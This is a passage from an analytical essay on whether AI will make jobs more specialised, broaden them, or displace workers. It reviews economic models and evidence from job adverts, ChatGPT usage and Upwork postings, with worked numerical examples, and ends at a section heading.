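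Better evidence comes from the text of job adverts. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, used adverts from 1960 to 2000 to track how much routine work American jobs contained. Routine work declined at least as much because tasks changed within occupations as because workers moved between them. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give examples of such changes. After the power loom arrived, large numbers of weavers kept working but spent their time fixing faults and minding several looms. Machinists who had positioned cutting tools by hand moved on to programming and monitoring computer-controlled ones.

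These findings show that jobs changed, but not that they became more specialised. Edmond and Mongey (2021) provide more relevant evidence in *Unbundling Labor*. They found that high-skill occupations in the United States had become more different from one another in the skills they require, which is what growing specialisation would produce. Low-skill occupations had become more alike. A worker who moves from a warehouse to a shop today can probably use more of the same skills in both jobs than a similar worker once could. The historical case for specialisation is therefore mainly about skilled work.

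### Easy tasks and hard tasks

One explanation for this split comes from accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose pay and numbers moved in opposite directions after computers arrived. In 1980, inventory clerks earned $14.30 an hour and accounting clerks $13.07, adjusted for inflation. By 2018, inventory clerks earned $12.43 and accounting clerks $18.17. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) proposes a model to explain this reversal and tests it on 303 occupations.

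The model has two assumptions. The first is that tasks differ in the expertise they need, and a person who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. The second is that everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that machines do not do. For instance, an economist who travels to a conference also files the expenses claim, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

Suppose an accounting clerk files documents, does arithmetic and reconciles accounts, and these tasks have difficulties of 1, 2 and 4, an average of 2.3. If software takes over the filing and arithmetic, the average rises to 4. Now suppose an inventory clerk calculates prices, counts stock and stacks shelves, with difficulties of 3, 1 and 1, an average of 1.7. If software takes over the calculations, the average falls to 1, and almost anyone can do the remaining work. Both clerks now do fewer kinds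 of task, but only the accounting clerk has specialised in the sense of doing more difficult work on average.

Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions, rather than judging each task by hand. They treated a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to one field, as many engineering and masonry terms do. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 by similarity of meaning to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. This method could rate a task as expert because its description contains jargon, even if the task is not difficult, but the scores do predict pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure paid 16 to 31 per cent more, with education and broad type of occupation held constant.

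Between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by 18 per cent in occupations whose required expertise rose by one standard deviation. Employment tended to fall where required expertise rose and to grow where it declined. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that gained more tasks than they lost grew. Autor and Thompson treat a change in the number of tasks as a change in the demand for workers, and a change in required expertise as a change in the supply of people who qualify.

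The supply explanation is easier to accept for inventory clerks than for accounting clerks. Removing a hard task plainly lets in people who could not do it, but removing an easy one disqualifies nobody who was already doing the hard ones. The explanation works if many accounting clerks in 1980 did mostly filing, and so lost the part of the job they were good at, but this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every clerk did every task. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possibility, that software made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer. If so, the loss of a third of accounting jobs was simply displacement, and the specialisation describes the jobs that were left.

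The same task can be easy in one occupation and hard in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor and a skilled task for an editorial assistant. Basic coding is routine for a senior software engineer but a large part of what a junior developer can offer. An AI model that codes and proofreads could therefore make the professor and the senior engineer more specialised, and the assistant and the junior developer easier to replace.

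An occupation can also lose its skilled tasks first and its less skilled ones later. Amazon's inventory systems took the thinking out of warehouse work, and its newer robots are now taking over the lifting. Autor and Thompson expect that this could leave fewer warehouse jobs, but more technical and better paid ones.

The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion online job adverts from six continents for *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026). It estimates that 22 per cent of advertised jobs are "professionalised", meaning that AI removes routine work and leaves the expert part, and 52 per cent are "democratised", meaning that AI lowers the skill needed. The remaining quarter have little exposure to AI. Of the adverts for affected jobs, about 70 per cent (52 / 74) are therefore for jobs that AI makes less expert, including software developers, loan officers and finance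 managers.

On PwC's figures, the professionalised jobs are growing twice as fast as the democratised ones, and their wage growth since 2021 has been 42 per cent higher. The difference in wages fits Autor and Thompson's history, but the difference in job growth contradicts it, since occupations that became more expert used to shrink relative to others. Adverts measure hiring, not the number of people employed, and a firm that replaces leavers more often will advertise more. The boom and slump in technology hiring since 2021 may also have held back the democratised group, which includes software developers. PwC's estimate is a reason to doubt that most jobs will become more expert, but not a reliable guide to how many people will hold the jobs that do.

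### Weak and strong bundles

Autor and Thompson assume that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, examine when they do. In their model a job consists of two tasks, and AI can either assist a person who still does both or do one task by itself while a person does the other. The firm's choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks. When that cost is low, the bundle is weak and the human job shrinks to the remaining task. A strong bundle is expensive to separate, so the person keeps the whole job and does it better with AI's help.

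Suppose a customer's problem takes a support agent an hour, half of it spent looking up records and half negotiating a solution, and the agent costs $40 an hour. If AI halves the time spent on records, the problem takes 45 minutes and costs $30. If AI handles the records alone at no cost, the agent spends 30 minutes negotiating, which costs $20, plus the time needed to catch up on the case. Splitting the job between AI and the agent is therefore cheaper than having AI assist with the records only if catching up takes less than 15 minutes.

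Better AI doesn't necessarily narrow a job. It can make the tasks harder to separate, because the same improvement may help the agent who does all of them. If AI cuts the records work to five minutes while the agent stays in charge, splitting off that work saves time only if the hand-off takes less than five minutes.

Both arrangements reduce the work needed for each customer. To keep all its agents busy, the firm needs a third more customers if the bundle holds, and up to twice as many if it splits. The effect on employment in the model of Garicano and colleagues therefore depends on demand. If the job splits, work is lost to machines in the usual way when customers do not buy much more as the price falls. A strong bundle reduces the extra demand needed to avoid job losses, but some is still needed.

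In *The task is not the job*, an essay for the newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano lists three things that keep the tasks in a job bundled together. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer service firm in Hangzhou had used a specialised AI model for two years and still kept human agents, because a routine call can turn into a delicate one and constant switching between AI and a person would cost too much. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a doctor who has spoken to the patient reads the scan more accurately. The third is responsibility. If AI drafts a document that a person signs, the client needs to know whom to blame for any errors.

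Accountants and bookkeeping clerks illustrate the difference. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. About 1.6 million people now work in the occupation in the United States, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will grow 5 per cent by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6 per cent. Garicano's explanation is that accountants interpret the law for particular clients and take legal responsibility for audits, whereas recording transactions is easy to separate from other work. The growth in accountants up to now has been observed, but the figures for 2034 are forecasts and could have missed the effect of AI.

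Travel agents are a more useful test because the internet has already changed their work. Booking flights and hotels was a weak bundle, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed became more specialised, moving towards planning expensive, personalised trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. As with the accounting clerks, average pay probably rose partly because the lowest earners left.

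The theory would be more useful if somebody could measure the strength of a bundle in advance. In *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a talk for the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy, Garicano conceded that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Without such a measure, people may call a bundle strong just because the job still exists. Coy reports one attempt to avoid this in *May Your Job Be Messy*. On this view, unpredictability protects a job only if it is difficult to handle. A shop greeter deals with unpredictable people all day, but Garicano thinks a kiosk could take over because the job demands little thought.

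### Whose pay rises when the remaining tasks grow

Averages for an occupation also hide differences between the people in it. If AI takes over document review, a lawyer who was hired for being quick at it loses an advantage, while a colleague who is better with clients can spend more time with them. Freund and Mann have tried to estimate how many people are in each group.

In Freund and Mann's model, a worker's pay in an occupation depends on how good that person is at each task, weighted by the share of time the task takes. (Strictly, the weighted sum of skills and a term common to everyone in the occupation together give the logarithm of the wage.) The June 2026 version of their paper gives an example of an occupation with four tasks, whose weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. When machines take over the first task, its time goes to the other three in proportion, and their weights become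 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375.

Automating a task changes a person's pay by the task's weight multiplied by the difference between their average skill at the remaining tasks and their skill at the automated one. Suppose the automated task has a weight of 0.2. A lawyer with a skill of 1.0 at that task and an average of 0.5 at the others loses about 10 per cent of their pay, since 0.2 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.1. A lawyer with a skill of 0.5 at the automated task and an average of 1.0 at the others gains about 10 per cent. Any effect of the technology on pay across the whole occupation is added to these changes.

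Nobody records how good each worker is at each task, so Freund and Mann inferred it from the occupations people chose and what they earned. They grouped some 19,000 official task descriptions into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among these types. They then took career data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of Americans since 1979, and found the distribution of skills that would make the observed occupations and wages most likely.

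They explain why this works using the example of economists and software engineers. Both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has done both jobs, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their wage as an economist then indicates how well they write. If someone has only ever been an economist, that choice suggests they did not code well enough for engineering to be more attractive.

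For AI, they assumed that language models automate a share of each type of task equal to its exposure score, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues. In the June 2026 version, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average because they can concentrate on what they do best, while workers in highly exposed occupations lose on average because machines take over what they do best. The largest gains and losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of those who lose stay because their pay would also fall in the other occupations that suit them, which have changed in the same way. People who move into exposed occupations tend to gain, because the task that had kept them out is now automated.

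Social skills become more valuable in these projections and analytical skills less so. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, who tend to have more analytical skill. Both patterns disappear when Freund and Mann hold task weights fixed, which they take as evidence that reshaping jobs affects pay even where nobody is dismissed.

Some of the results depend on whether prices can adjust. The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed and finds that people who had specialised in processing information leave the exposed office jobs and lose pay, while those who stay because they are good with customers gain. The newer version lets prices adjust and finds that many of those who stay lose too. Both versions find that people in the same occupation fare very differently, which seems the safest result to rely on.

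Freund and Mann's model also assumes much of what would have to be shown to support the specialisation view. In the model, everyone works full time, so workers always spend the hours AI frees on their remaining tasks, and firms never cut staff. Skills don't change, so a lawyer who was weak with clients stays weak however much practice the new job brings. The skill estimates come from people born between 1957 and 1964, who are now at or near retirement. The projections are best read as estimates of who would gain and lose if firms kept everybody on.

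### The last tenth of a job

The main objection to the specialisation view is that firms may not keep everybody on, and may pay less to those they keep. In the July 2026 talk, Garicano said that the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation. If AI can pass work back and forth at low cost, it takes over one task after another until little of the job is left. More people can do the remaining tasks than could do the original job, so pay falls. Low coordination costs also made specialists more productive in Becker and Murphy's model, but there people divided the tasks among themselves, whereas in Garicano's case AI gets most of them.

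Dario Amodei made the optimistic case in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, examines when this would be good news. By the simple rule applied to the accounts office, a firm that automates nine-tenths of the work has to sell ten times as much to keep all its staff. Few occupations have seen demand grow that much as prices fell, so for the change to be good news, the job has to improve in some other way as well.

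The freed time may make the remaining work better. In a model that Gans developed with Avi Goldfarb, a service consists of several essential tasks, and doing one of them badly spoils the whole service. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can spend the time on strategy, and clients will pay more for a better strategy. But extra attention has diminishing returns. If the value of advice rises with the square root of the time spent on it, for example, spending ten times as long makes the advice only about three times as valuable. The firm may therefore prefer to give each client a little more time and employ fewer lawyers.

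Pay also depends on what the last tenth of the job consists of. As with the two kinds of clerk, it should hold up if that tenth is the hard part and fall if it is watching a screen or carrying boxes. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds the number of tasks in the job as a condition, alongside how much more customers buy when prices fall. In an occupation with many tasks, workers can spend the freed time on the others. Imas is more worried than most people about lorry driving and warehouse work, which involve relatively few tasks.

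The firm could also reorganise the remaining work. Gans describes two ways to do this when AI takes over a task that a job was built around. One broad role can combine the remaining tasks with supervision of the AI, or two specialists can divide them. In the formal version of the argument, automation splits a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, the job tends to become broader instead.

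Specialisation may also make jobs easier to automate. In his account of the pin workshop, Smith thought that people invent machines for a task more readily once it is somebody's whole job, because the task is simple and they think about nothing else. Garicano similarly expects AI to replace people soonest in work that consists of a single, clear task whose result is easy to check. A firm that responds to AI by dividing its jobs more finely may therefore be making them easier to automate later. This risk is smaller for specialists whose work is narrow but hard to check, such as a doctor who treats only rare cancers.

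AI may remove the junior jobs that lead to a specialised job, even where the specialised job itself is safe. In Gans's model, a senior job can keep its bundle of tasks because only the person doing it knows enough about each case to run the machine, and the junior job of doing the automated task then disappears. The partners of a law firm, for example, might review documents with AI themselves and become more productive specialists. The firm would then have fewer associates learning the work, and eventually fewer people qualified to replace the partners.

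## The case that AI makes jobs broader

Supporters of the broadening view expect AI to add more kinds of task to many jobs, as people take on work they used to pass to specialists. For example, a law partner might review documents with AI instead of sending them to an associate. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* describes a small-business owner who drafts copy, reviews a contract and does basic financial analysis alone. It also describes a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst, and a marketer who fixes a website without waiting for a developer.

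Specialists exist partly because people need years to get good at a task, but AI can make a beginner passable at once. In the illustrative version of Becker and Murphy's model, if AI halves the gain from specialising (*b* = 4) but leaves the coordination cost unchanged (*c* = 2), the best team shrinks from four specialists to one generalist. This can happen even if the generalist's work is worse than the specialist's. A salesperson using AI may produce a cruder analysis than an analyst would, but it is ready in minutes and nobody has to explain the question to a colleague.

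### One check for several steps

The October 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* has the most detailed model of how one person could take on more of the work. Mert Demirer and four co-authors treat production as a sequence of steps, which economists usually call tasks. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps while the person checks only the output of the last one, an arrangement the economists call a chain.

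One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps in response to a single request, the data scientist defines the question, checks only the report and presents it.

A chain saves checking time but is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed. If a person retries until an attempt works, and each attempt takes *t* minutes to prompt and check and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t*/*q*. For a chain, the expected time is the last step's checking time divided by the product of all the steps' success probabilities. The table uses the economists' numbers, with times in minutes.

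| Step | By hand | One attempt with AI | Chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person does the early and middle steps and uses AI for the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6 minutes. AI does the middle step even though a person could do it in about half the time, because doing it by hand would break the chain and lose the saving on the early step.

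The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, AI isn't worth using and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both and the work takes about 24 minutes. Exposure scores, which count the tasks that AI can do, would be the same in both cases.

AI could broaden jobs by completing chains of tasks, because the worker then needs only enough skill to check the final result. A product manager who can judge a report but could not have built the analysis behind it might do much of a data scientist's job.

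This argument depends on people recognising bad work outside their own field. In the model they always do, since they retry until an attempt succeeds. The marketer can see whether the website works again. But a small-business owner may not know enough to notice that a contract lacks an important clause.

### Wider jobs need dearer workers

Over a longer period, the firm can also change how it divides the steps between people. In the model, every skill a job requires adds to the wage, and the firm pays that wage for every hour, including those spent on the easiest part. The cost of a job is therefore its total skill multiplied by its total time. For example, a university pays a professor's rate for the minutes spent wiping the board. If wages were the only consideration, a firm would give every task to a different person to avoid paying for unused skills.

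Splitting a job between people takes extra time because the work has to be handed over, and this is harder at some points than at others. A signed-off specification is easier to pass on than a half-finished analysis. Professors wipe their own boards because finding and briefing somebody else in the middle of a lecture would take more time than it saved.

In the economists' example, task A needs a skill of 3 and takes an hour, task B needs a skill of 1 and takes two hours, and task C needs a skill of 2 and takes two hours. Handing off the work takes three hours after A and half an hour after B. With three separate workers, the cost is 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 × (2 + 0.5) + 2 × 2 = 18.5. If one person does both A and B, the cost is (3 + 1) × (1 + 2 + 0.5) + 2 × 2 = 18.

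The first two columns below follow from the economists' numbers, and the other two each change one task. In the third, AI does task A, and the person checking it needs a skill of only 1. In the fourth, AI does task C, and checking it takes a tenth of the skill and a tenth of the time.

| Division of work | Free hand-offs | Costly hand-offs | Costly hand-offs, AI does A | Costly hand-offs, AI does C |
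|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | **9** | 18.5 | **10.5** | 14.5 |
| A and B together, C separate | 16 | **18** | 11 | 14.0 |
| A separate, B and C together | 15 | 24 | 16 | 14.6 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 30 | 20 | **13.4** |

Whether AI splits or merges jobs here depends on which task it does. When AI does task A, the cheapest arrangement is three specialists. The firm had joined A and B to avoid paying a highly skilled worker for a three-hour hand-off, and that worker is no longer so expensive. If AI does task C instead, one generalist is cheapest, because the remaining check is too small to be worth a half-hour hand-off.

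AI may also shorten hand-offs, which favours narrower jobs. The column with free hand-offs shows the extreme case. Demirer and co-authors therefore do not predict whether jobs will get broader. In their model, that depends on how much skill and time AI removes from tasks compared with the coordination that remains.

The model also assumes that the skills for different tasks do not overlap, so each added task raises the wage by its full amount. In practice, somebody who can write a sales pitch already has many of the skills needed to write an advert. The model probably overstates the cost of broad jobs that combine related tasks, and these are the jobs most likely to appear.

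### Machines that need context

Gans weighs a similar pair of costs, but models a job's pay as depending on its hardest task rather than on the sum of its skills. A broad job is then expensive because a highly paid person spends time on easy work.

In this model, machines with a standard interface split jobs, while machines that need knowledge of the case widen them. An expenses system that reads a photograph of a receipt would probably split a job, because anyone can use it. An AI model that drafts replies to clients is more useful to an account manager who remembers what the firm promised last month than to a copywriter who doesn't, so the manager may take over the drafting. Gans derives the widening only for jobs below the highest level of expertise, and only while the number of different jobs stays the same.

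The two models differ on whether a broader job pays more. In Gans's model, a marketer who takes on easier tasks from a colleague earns no more, because the hardest task in the job has not changed. In the chaining model, any additional skill raises the wage. Gans's assumption is less encouraging for workers, who could end up with more varied jobs but no rise in pay.

Firms may also have little reason to redraw job boundaries quickly. In the example above, a firm that kept A and B together and C separate after adopting AI would have costs less than 5 per cent above the minimum. Gans finds that when technology changes gradually, the best job design shifts in proportion to the change, but redrawing jobs to match saves much less. Job descriptions could therefore lag well behind what AI makes possible, though a machine with a standard interface can still cause a sudden reorganisation.

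Nobody has yet tested these predictions about job boundaries directly. Demirer and co-authors did not try because they think firms have had too little time to reorganise. They did test the chaining part, using records of AI use, 525 groups of business processes and the task lists in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Steps that people do with AI tend to come one after another, and a step is more likely to involve AI when its neighbours do. A language model put the O*NET tasks in order, but the business processes were already in order and gave similar results.

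### What people ask ChatGPT

Supporters of the broadening view are most likely to quote a figure from OpenAI. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages that Americans in eight fields, including law, sales and design, had sent to ChatGPT. They used a language model to match each message to the closest work activity in O*NET, and compared that activity with those usual for the sender's occupation.

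| Kind of message | Share of all work messages | Share without generic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as writing emails | 61.5% | |
| Typical of the sender's occupation | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Typical of another occupation | 16.8% | 43.5% |

With generic messages excluded, the share ranged from 28 to 77 per cent across the eight fields and was highest in customer service and design. People most often borrowed tasks from marketing and engineering. A quarter of the marketing messages from users outside marketing were about promotional material such as adverts, flyers and social media posts. Specialist design tasks hardly spread, making up 1.7 per cent of messages from users outside design.

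Many people therefore use AI for tasks outside their occupation. But a message is only an attempt at a task, and Chin and Richmond could not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was or whether a specialist checked it afterwards. The 43.5 per cent figure also leaves out three-fifths of the messages, so the share of all messages, one in six, is a better guide to how much of people's AI use crosses occupational lines.

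Even one in six probably overstates the share of their work that does so, because people ask for help with what they find unfamiliar. An accountant who reconciles ledgers every month has little need to ask how. The messages also came from people's individual ChatGPT accounts, although the researchers identified their occupations from company accounts. If people keep more of their main work in the company account, their individual accounts will make their jobs look more varied than they are.

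The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with work before AI. Salespeople made flyers and office managers fixed printers long before ChatGPT, and O*NET would count both as crossing into another occupation. Among users who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9 per cent of all messages crossed into another occupation in workspaces of two to five accounts, compared with 16.3 per cent in those with more than 100. Chin and Richmond plausibly suggest that people in small organisations may turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. But people in small firms have always done a wider range of tasks, and the heaviest users show no steady pattern across workspace sizes.

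### What clients ask freelancers to do

Project postings are more useful evidence because they show which combinations of tasks clients will pay for. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared AI-related postings with others. A language model labelled a posting AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. The researchers then sorted the requested work into more than 400 standard tasks.

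AI-related postings contained 3.35 tasks on average, 5 per cent more than the 3.19 in other postings. They were more likely to ask for three or four tasks and less likely to ask for one or two, but no more likely to ask for five or more. This suggests slightly broader work, but it compares two kinds of project rather than the same kind before and after AI. The difference may arise because a project such as building a chatbot involves more tasks than one such as designing a logo.

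AI-related postings combined tasks in more unusual ways than other postings did. The researchers called a pair of tasks uncommon if fewer than 200 postings had contained both before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the task pairs in the average AI-related posting, compared with 2.4 per cent in the average posting of other kinds. Nearly all of the uncommon pairs joined two tasks that clients had often requested before, but seldom together.

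Much of that gap arises because AI tasks had fewer chances to appear alongside others before the boom. An appendix to the study separates AI tasks from traditional ones. In AI-related postings, only 3.4 per cent of pairs made up of two traditional tasks were uncommon, or 2.2 per cent under a different definition of an AI task. Both figures are close to the 2.4 per cent in other postings, which the study weights slightly differently. The clearest change is that clients now add AI tasks to familiar work, such as AI-generated video to ordinary editing. There is little sign that AI leads them to combine traditional tasks in new ways.

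The data on pay and hours point more to bigger projects than to broader skills. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. If these projects needed people with many more skills, the chaining model and common sense would both predict a larger gap in hourly pay. Chin and colleagues present all these differences as descriptive, since clients who want AI work may differ from other clients in many ways.

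Freelance projects also differ from jobs because a client can add a task without changing anyone's contract, training or career. This makes freelance work a good place to look for early changes but a poor guide to how employers will define jobs. Both companies have an interest in the results, since OpenAI sells the tool that is supposed to broaden people's work and Upwork earns its money from freelance contracts. Both studies state their limits, and the small difference in the number of tasks is hardly flattering, but independent researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis of private messages.

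### What job descriptions contain

Public bodies have studied the question using official descriptions of occupations. *Our Gen AI Transition*, a study by the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, uses the term hybridisation for jobs becoming more similar and perhaps merging. It suggests that as AI automates routine tasks common to many occupations, the remaining tasks will make jobs more alike.

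To test this, Jobs and Skills Australia used software to turn each task description in the national classification into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. It averaged these lists for each occupation and measured how similar each pair of occupations was. It then repeated the calculation with less weight on the tasks that AI could automate. Pairs that became more similar were candidates for merging. The largest increase was between gallery, library and museum technicians and visual merchandisers, who arrange shop displays. Their similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical.

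Most occupations, however, became less similar. This is less surprising than the agency's summary implies. If what many occupations share is record-keeping and paperwork, removing it leaves the tasks that make each one distinctive. A nurse and a police officer both fill in forms, for example, and their jobs have less in common without them.

The agency also looked for specialisation by giving more weight to tasks that AI could assist. The results were more positive, and it concluded that the potential for hybridisation was weak and the potential for specialisation was stronger. But it again looked for a rise in similarity between occupations, reasoning that a cluster of similar AI-assisted tasks could form a new specialist role. The same rise could mean that the occupations are merging, so the evidence for specialisation is less convincing than the evidence against hybridisation.

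The agency stresses that neither result is a forecast. The task descriptions date from 2013, and the estimates of what AI could do came from GPT-4. The method also measures similarity in wording rather than in the work itself, and it leaves out new tasks, licensing rules and employers' choices.

Job adverts show more directly what employers want. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, extracted tasks from 752.6 million Chinese adverts posted between January 2022 and June 2026. Tasks that language models could take over became less common, mainly because employers advertised fewer posts in the occupations that contained them. Within the occupations that remained, the mix of tasks stayed about the same on average.

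This is evidence against rapid change in either direction. If AI were removing tasks from jobs, the remaining jobs should contain fewer tasks exposed to AI, and Chen and colleagues found no systematic sign of that. If people were taking on many new tasks with AI's help, some of those should have appeared in adverts too. But the measure tracks how exposed the tasks are, so it could miss jobs that broadened by adding tasks about as exposed as the old ones. Employers may also reuse old adverts long after the work has changed.

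A few years of stable adverts also do not rule out a sudden change later. In one example in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm's AI improves steadily, but the firm leaves its workflow unchanged for long stretches. It then reorganises the workflow all at once, when AI becomes reliable enough to run a longer chain of tasks.

### The person who used to do the task

When one person's job gets broader, somebody else usually loses a task, and the Upwork study gives some idea of who. Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of freelance work by how common they were in ChatGPT conversations relative to Upwork postings. Categories that were relatively common in ChatGPT tended to lose share of postings, and the less common ones tended to gain it. This held for 43 of the 63. Of the exceptions, six were relatively common in ChatGPT but gained share, and 14 were less common but lost it.

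Content writing fits the pattern best. Its share of ChatGPT use was about three times its earlier share of Upwork postings, and between early 2023 and early 2025 postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Demand for video and animation held up much better, perhaps because clients still need somebody to deliver a finished film. The study cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, but the most likely explanation for the fall in writing work is that clients now draft many of their own blog posts and product descriptions, which makes their jobs slightly broader.

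## The case that displacement outruns job creation

The displacement view uses the same model as the creation view, in which machines take over old tasks while people start on new ones. Its supporters accept that technology has always created tasks, but they argue that since the late 1980s new tasks have made up for only about half of those lost, and that AI may take over the new tasks too.

### Seventy years of American wages

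The first claim comes from *Automation and New Tasks*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo measured labour demand as the total wages American employers paid per head of population. Nobody records which tasks machines take over, so they inferred this from the share of income that went to workers in each of about 60 industries.

Acemoglu and Restrepo began with the growth of total wages and removed what other causes could explain. Rising output per head lifts wages even if workers and machines keep the same tasks. Spending can also move from industries that pay most of their income to workers towards industries that pay them a smaller share. Labour can become more expensive relative to machines, which changes its share of income even when the division of tasks stays the same. They attributed the remainder to changes in the tasks themselves, counting a fall in an industry's labour share over about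 five years as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. For example, if the share falls from 60 to 57 per cent and nothing else explains it, displacement has removed 5 per cent of that industry's demand for labour, or about 1 per cent a year.

| Effect on labour demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net change from tasks | −0.01% | −0.35% |
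| Productivity growth | +2.4% | +1.5% |

For forty years, new tasks created about as much demand for labour as automation removed. Over the next thirty years, automation took over tasks almost 50 per cent faster than before, while new tasks arrived about 25 per cent more slowly. The resulting gap of 0.35 per cent a year left labour demand about 10 per cent lower than if the two effects had stayed equal.

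Slower productivity growth cut the growth of labour demand by about 0.9 percentage points a year, compared with a third of a point from the change in tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" technologies, such as automated telephone menus, which are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. A so-so machine displaces as many people as a much better one but makes customers hardly any richer. By this reasoning, an AI system that does a clerk's work for a hundredth of the cost is better for everyone else than one that does it for nine-tenths of the cost, though the clerk loses the work either way.

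The estimates are rough. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same five years, the method captures only the difference. Both rates are therefore probably too low, although the gap between them is unaffected. An industry's labour share can also fall because firms moved work abroad or raised prices and kept the profit. But the share fell more in industries that installed more robots and tended to rise in those with more new job titles, which suggests changes in tasks account for much of the pattern. In the patent evidence, automation also gained on augmentation after 1980. All of these figures predate generative AI, so they show only that the creation of new tasks can fall behind automation.

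### New tasks that machines can learn too

Earlier machines mostly did one thing, so people did any new task until somebody designed a machine for it. An AI system can often start a new task from written instructions, and once one copy can do it, every copy can. A bank that decided in 2015 to send its clients a weekly report on risks to their suppliers would have hired analysts to write it. A bank that decides to do so now may give the report to AI from the first week, raising its output without creating work for people.

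In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors first made less important in farming and then replaced. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960. Their number had grown throughout the railway age, partly because horses still had to haul goods to the station, so six decades of rising employment alongside new machines did not predict the later decline. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept working, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed.

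Leontief's comparison depends on people, like horses, having a fixed set of abilities that machines will one day match. Horses could pull and carry, and they had no other work to move to once engines did both more cheaply. People have moved on to other tasks for two centuries, so the comparison holds only if AI can also learn whatever they would do next. Even then, people could have an income without wages, because they can own shares and vote for taxes on those who do.

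Daniel Susskind's *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes the more modest assumption that machines will keep becoming able to do more kinds of task, which Susskind calls task encroachment. The model has two kinds of capital. One helps workers with their tasks, as a spreadsheet helps an analyst, and the other does the tasks in their place. As the second kind becomes more plentiful and productive, it takes over tasks in which the first kind used to help people, and workers crowd into the tasks that remain. If this capital keeps accumulating, wages eventually fall to zero.

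The argument holds only if machines keep taking over tasks without limit and people find no new tasks in which they keep a lasting advantage. It does not require a date by which machines can do everything. Susskind and supporters of the creation view disagree mainly about whether people will find such tasks.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes much stronger assumptions about technology. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. It divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. In the model, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck task but may leave some supplementary work to people, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's view that much of what people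 do today could be supplementary.

Even if people kept that work, their share of national income would shrink as computing power grew. In the long run of the model, output is *Y* = *A* × (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the computing power in use, *H* is the computing power needed to reproduce everything people do, and *A* is a constant. Workers receive *H* / (*C* + *H*) of national income. That share is a half if computers have the same capacity as people, a tenth if they have nine times the capacity, and a hundredth if they have 99 times. If everybody stopped working, output would fall by only that fraction.

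Total wages in this formula are *A* × *H*, which stays the same as *C* grows. Workers' pay in Restrepo's model therefore stops rising while the economy grows, but they do not starve like Leontief's horses or see their pay fall to zero as in Susskind's model. Wages fall, however, if AI also learns to do human work with less computing power, because *H* then shrinks.

### How fast AI is improving

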